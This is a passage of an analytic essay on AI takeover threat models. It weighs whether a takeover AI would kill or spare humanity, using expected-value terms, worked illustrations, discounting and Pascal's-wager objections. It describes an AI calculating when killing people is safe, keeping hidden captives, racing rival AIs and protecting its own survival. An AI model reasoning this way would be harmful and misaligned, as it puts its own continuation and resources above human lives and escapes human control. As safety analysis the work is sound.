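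The danger people pose to the AI therefore depends largely on timing. A very weak AI would be foolish to attack, since a failed attack would get it switched off, and a very strong one would have little to fear. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources. People would be in most danger in between, when the AI could kill most of them but could not be sure of surviving if it left them alone.

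Killing people would also be risky for the AI. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Matthew Barnett points out that people would fight back, that the AI would have to overcome whatever laws and institutions protected them, and that other AIs might then see it as violent and untrustworthy. The term r should therefore measure how much more danger the AI faces if it spares people than if it attacks them. Early on, r could be negative, which would give the AI a good reason, unrelated to aliens, to leave people alone. Turchin suggests that the AI could also win people's cooperation, for example by selling them medicines that slow ageing.

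Other AIs could be a more serious problem. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A few days' delay hardly changes the total resources that AIs will ever control, but it could decide which AI gets them. Suppose two equal AIs are each doubling their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. It ends up half the size of its rival and holds a third of the combined industry instead of half. The pause reduces its prospects by a third, compared with less than a billionth for a secure AI.

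Both AIs could agree to pause, but each would need to trust the other to pause too. Greenblatt lists an industrial race between AIs that cannot coordinate as one of the main cases in which a slight motive to spare people would fail. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race would end soon, and the winner would have to worry for less time about what people might build next.

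Greenblatt separately estimates deaths from the takeover itself. If industrial expansion doesn't cause human extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. These are guesses, and he says the real share could be close to zero or more than half. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that this dangerous transition might last longer than people usually expect.

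People might become dangerous again much later. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* mentions that they could side with a rival civilization at first contact, even with little chance of success. An AI that had policed people for half a billion years could presumably keep them from doing much harm, but aliens who wanted to weaken it might offer them help.

### Two illustrations

The two illustrations below use invented numbers and differ only in the early risk. In both, the AI has a one in ten chance of meeting aliens, a one in a thousand chance that having kept people alive improves the outcome, and 1% of its resources at stake. It doesn't discount the future, and keeping people alive takes a billionth of its resources.

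| | Illustration A: people are harmless | Illustration B: people are slightly dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a meeting (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that sparing people helps (h) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share at stake (w) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Discount factor (D) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected gain | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Resources given up (m) | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Early risk (r) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
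| Result | The gain is about 1,000 times the cost, so the AI spares people | The cost is about ten times the gain, so the AI kills them |

In illustration B, leaving people alive adds a one in 100,000 chance that the AI loses everything. Even this small risk outweighs the expected benefit. The AI would break even at a risk of about one in a million.

The same AI could start out in situation B and reach situation A a few years later, when people could no longer hurt it. But if it killed them while in B, it would have no chance to spare them in A.

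A young AI could also hide a few thousand captives somewhere secure and kill everyone else, which would remove most of the early risk. The AI would keep nearly all the benefit that the alien-model argument describes, but lose most of what it could gain from a reputation for good conduct.

The result is very sensitive to h and w. Some defenders of the argument put both p and h at about 10%, and set w to 1 because they think the AI's survival could be at stake. The expected gain is then 1%, so the AI should spare people unless they add more than a 1% chance of disaster. A sceptic might think that keeping people alive would improve only one meeting in ten million, and get an expected gain of one in ten billion. That is too little to justify giving up even a billionth, so the AI would kill people even if they posed no danger.

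In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone and warn readers not to let niche scenarios distract them from this. A rapid takeover, which they consider plausible, would leave people less time to interfere and shorten the delay needed to protect them. Both effects lower the cost of keeping people alive, so a confident prediction of extinction after such a takeover has to rest mainly on a very low expected gain.

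*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes that aliens should favour AIs that treated their creators well. Broadcasting this rule to aliens would work by increasing h. In illustration A, an increase of one in a million would by itself make up for the billionth that the AI gives up. In illustration B, h would have to rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred before the AI spared anyone, and a message that few aliens could receive seems unlikely to raise it that much.

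### The price of a long wait

Both illustrations set D to 1, so the AI cares as much about a galaxy in a billion years as about one today. An AI that simply wanted as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to care when they were made. If the AI does discount the future, at a constant rate ρ per year over a wait of T years,

D = e^(−ρT)

Suppose the meeting comes in a billion years, which is within the grabby aliens model's range. At a discount rate of one in 100 million per year, ρT is 10 and D is about 1/22,000. The expected gain in illustration A falls from one in a million to about one in 22 billion, so the AI no longer has enough reason to give up a billionth for people who pose no danger. The result in illustration A holds only if the discount rate is below about one in 145 million per year.

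These rates are very low by human standards. Economists debating how to weigh the interests of future generations usually discuss rates between zero and a few per cent per year. At 1% per year, anything a billion years away has a present value of practically zero.

It takes much less impatience to weaken the prospect of meeting aliens as a reason for sparing people than to weaken other reasons. Greenblatt says that a slight motive might not be enough if a month's delay cost the AI much more than a millionth of what it valued. This would require a discount rate of about one in 80,000 per year. At that rate, D over a billion years has more than 5,000 zeros after the decimal point. An AI that impatient could still spare people if it were slightly fond of them, because it would enjoy having them around from the start, but it would have no use for them if it wanted them only for a meeting with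 aliens.

Even an AI that valued all times equally would have to discount for the risk of not reaching the meeting with its goals intact. If it has a one in 100 million chance each year of being destroyed, or of changing so much that it no longer has the same goals, its chance of reaching the meeting intact is also about 1/22,000. It is unknown whether the risk could stay that low for so long. Copies spread over many galaxies would be very hard to destroy all at once, but with more copies, more of them might drift away from the original goals.

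Discounting matters less as the meeting gets closer. With 100 million years to go, the same rate gives a D of about 0.37. If people were still alive by then, the AI would have a much stronger reason to keep them alive than it had at the start. But the AI is most likely to kill people in its first years, when the meeting is farthest away and people are most dangerous to it.

### Whether an AI would act on tiny probabilities

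In illustration A, the AI acts on a one in 10,000 chance that it will meet aliens and do better because people are alive. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a good reason to believe in God. Turchin considers two objections to this kind of reasoning.

One objection is that an AI might ignore every offer that combines a tiny probability with an enormous payoff, and with good reason, since otherwise anyone could control it by promising vast rewards. Turchin replies that some of the probabilities in his letter are not small, but his main example is the chance that the AI is in a simulation, which doesn't support an argument about meeting real aliens. The chance of meeting aliens may not be small either, but there may be only a small chance that humans would make a difference when it happened.

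The effect of such a policy depends on the AI's cutoff. Suppose people are slightly dangerous, as in illustration B. An AI that ignored everything less likely than one in a thousand would disregard both the one in 10,000 chance that people help and the one in 100,000 chance that they destroy it. But the resources it gives up to keep them alive are a certain loss, so it would kill them to save even a billionth of its resources. If its cutoff were one in a million, it would count both chances and kill them because of the danger. It would spare them only if its cutoff happened to fall between the two chances.

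Turchin also argues that his reasons add up, so their total could be significant even if each is weak. This would be more convincing if the reasons were independent. All those that involve real encounters fail if the AI never meets aliens, and most of those based on reputation fail if aliens don't care about people. The AI would also have to add up the weak reasons for killing people.

The other objection is that the possible reactions of different aliens might cancel out. Some aliens might prefer a ruthless partner, perhaps because they want an ally in a war and see mercy as a weakness. Others might dislike humans. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* discusses a similar worry about simulators, who might select the AIs most willing to kill. If the AI knows nothing about who is out there, it may seem to have no more reason to please aliens who would favor an AI that spared humans than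 aliens who would favor one that killed them.

The chance that sparing people helps and the chance that it does harm would have to be almost equal to cancel out. In illustration A, suppose the first is one in a thousand and the second is 0.9 in a thousand. The difference is still a hundred times what the AI needs to justify giving up a billionth. The AI would be indifferent only if the two chances were within about 0.1% of each other. Such a close match would be a remarkable coincidence, although an AI that knew very little about aliens might be unsure which chance was larger.

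The AI should probably think that sparing people is more likely to help it than killing them. Aliens looking for an ally would have to worry that a ruthless one would turn on them, and an AI that gave up a billionth of its resources for people would be no weaker in a war. But if sparing people and killing them were almost equally likely to help, h would be small, and a much smaller early risk would make killing people the better choice.

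Turchin himself replies that killing humans and sparing them are not symmetrical choices, because the AI can kill people later but cannot undo having killed them. This argument is strong if the aliens might dislike humans. An AI that had kept humans alive could kill them after meeting such aliens, but one that had already killed them would have nothing to offer aliens who wanted them alive. The argument is weaker if the aliens prefer an AI with a record of ruthlessness, since killing humans at their request might not impress them. It is also weaker if the AI has scanned everyone first, because the killing would then be easier to reverse.

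Turchin adds that sparing people only requires the AI to do nothing, while accepting Pascal's wager requires people to change their lives. This is true of an AI that stays small. But an AI that expands its industry would kill people by default, as Greenblatt points out, so it would have to change its plans to keep them alive.

A more serious problem is that waiting can also be irreversible. If people switch the AI off or build a rival that defeats it, it can no longer kill them. Turchin says the AI could make the risk from people arbitrarily low, which is plausible for a mature AI but not for a young one. While people can still threaten it, the AI has to compare two irreversible losses, and losing its own existence would usually be far worse for it than losing the chance to show people to aliens.

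The value of keeping options open also declines as the AI learns more. At first it might spare people because it doesn't know what they could be useful for. After a million years of study, it might be confident that aliens would not care about them, or that its scans contained everything it could want. Even a small chance of changing its mind would add up over time. If it reconsidered once every million years, with a 1% chance each time of deciding that people were no longer worth keeping, their chance of surviving a billion years would be about one in 23,000.
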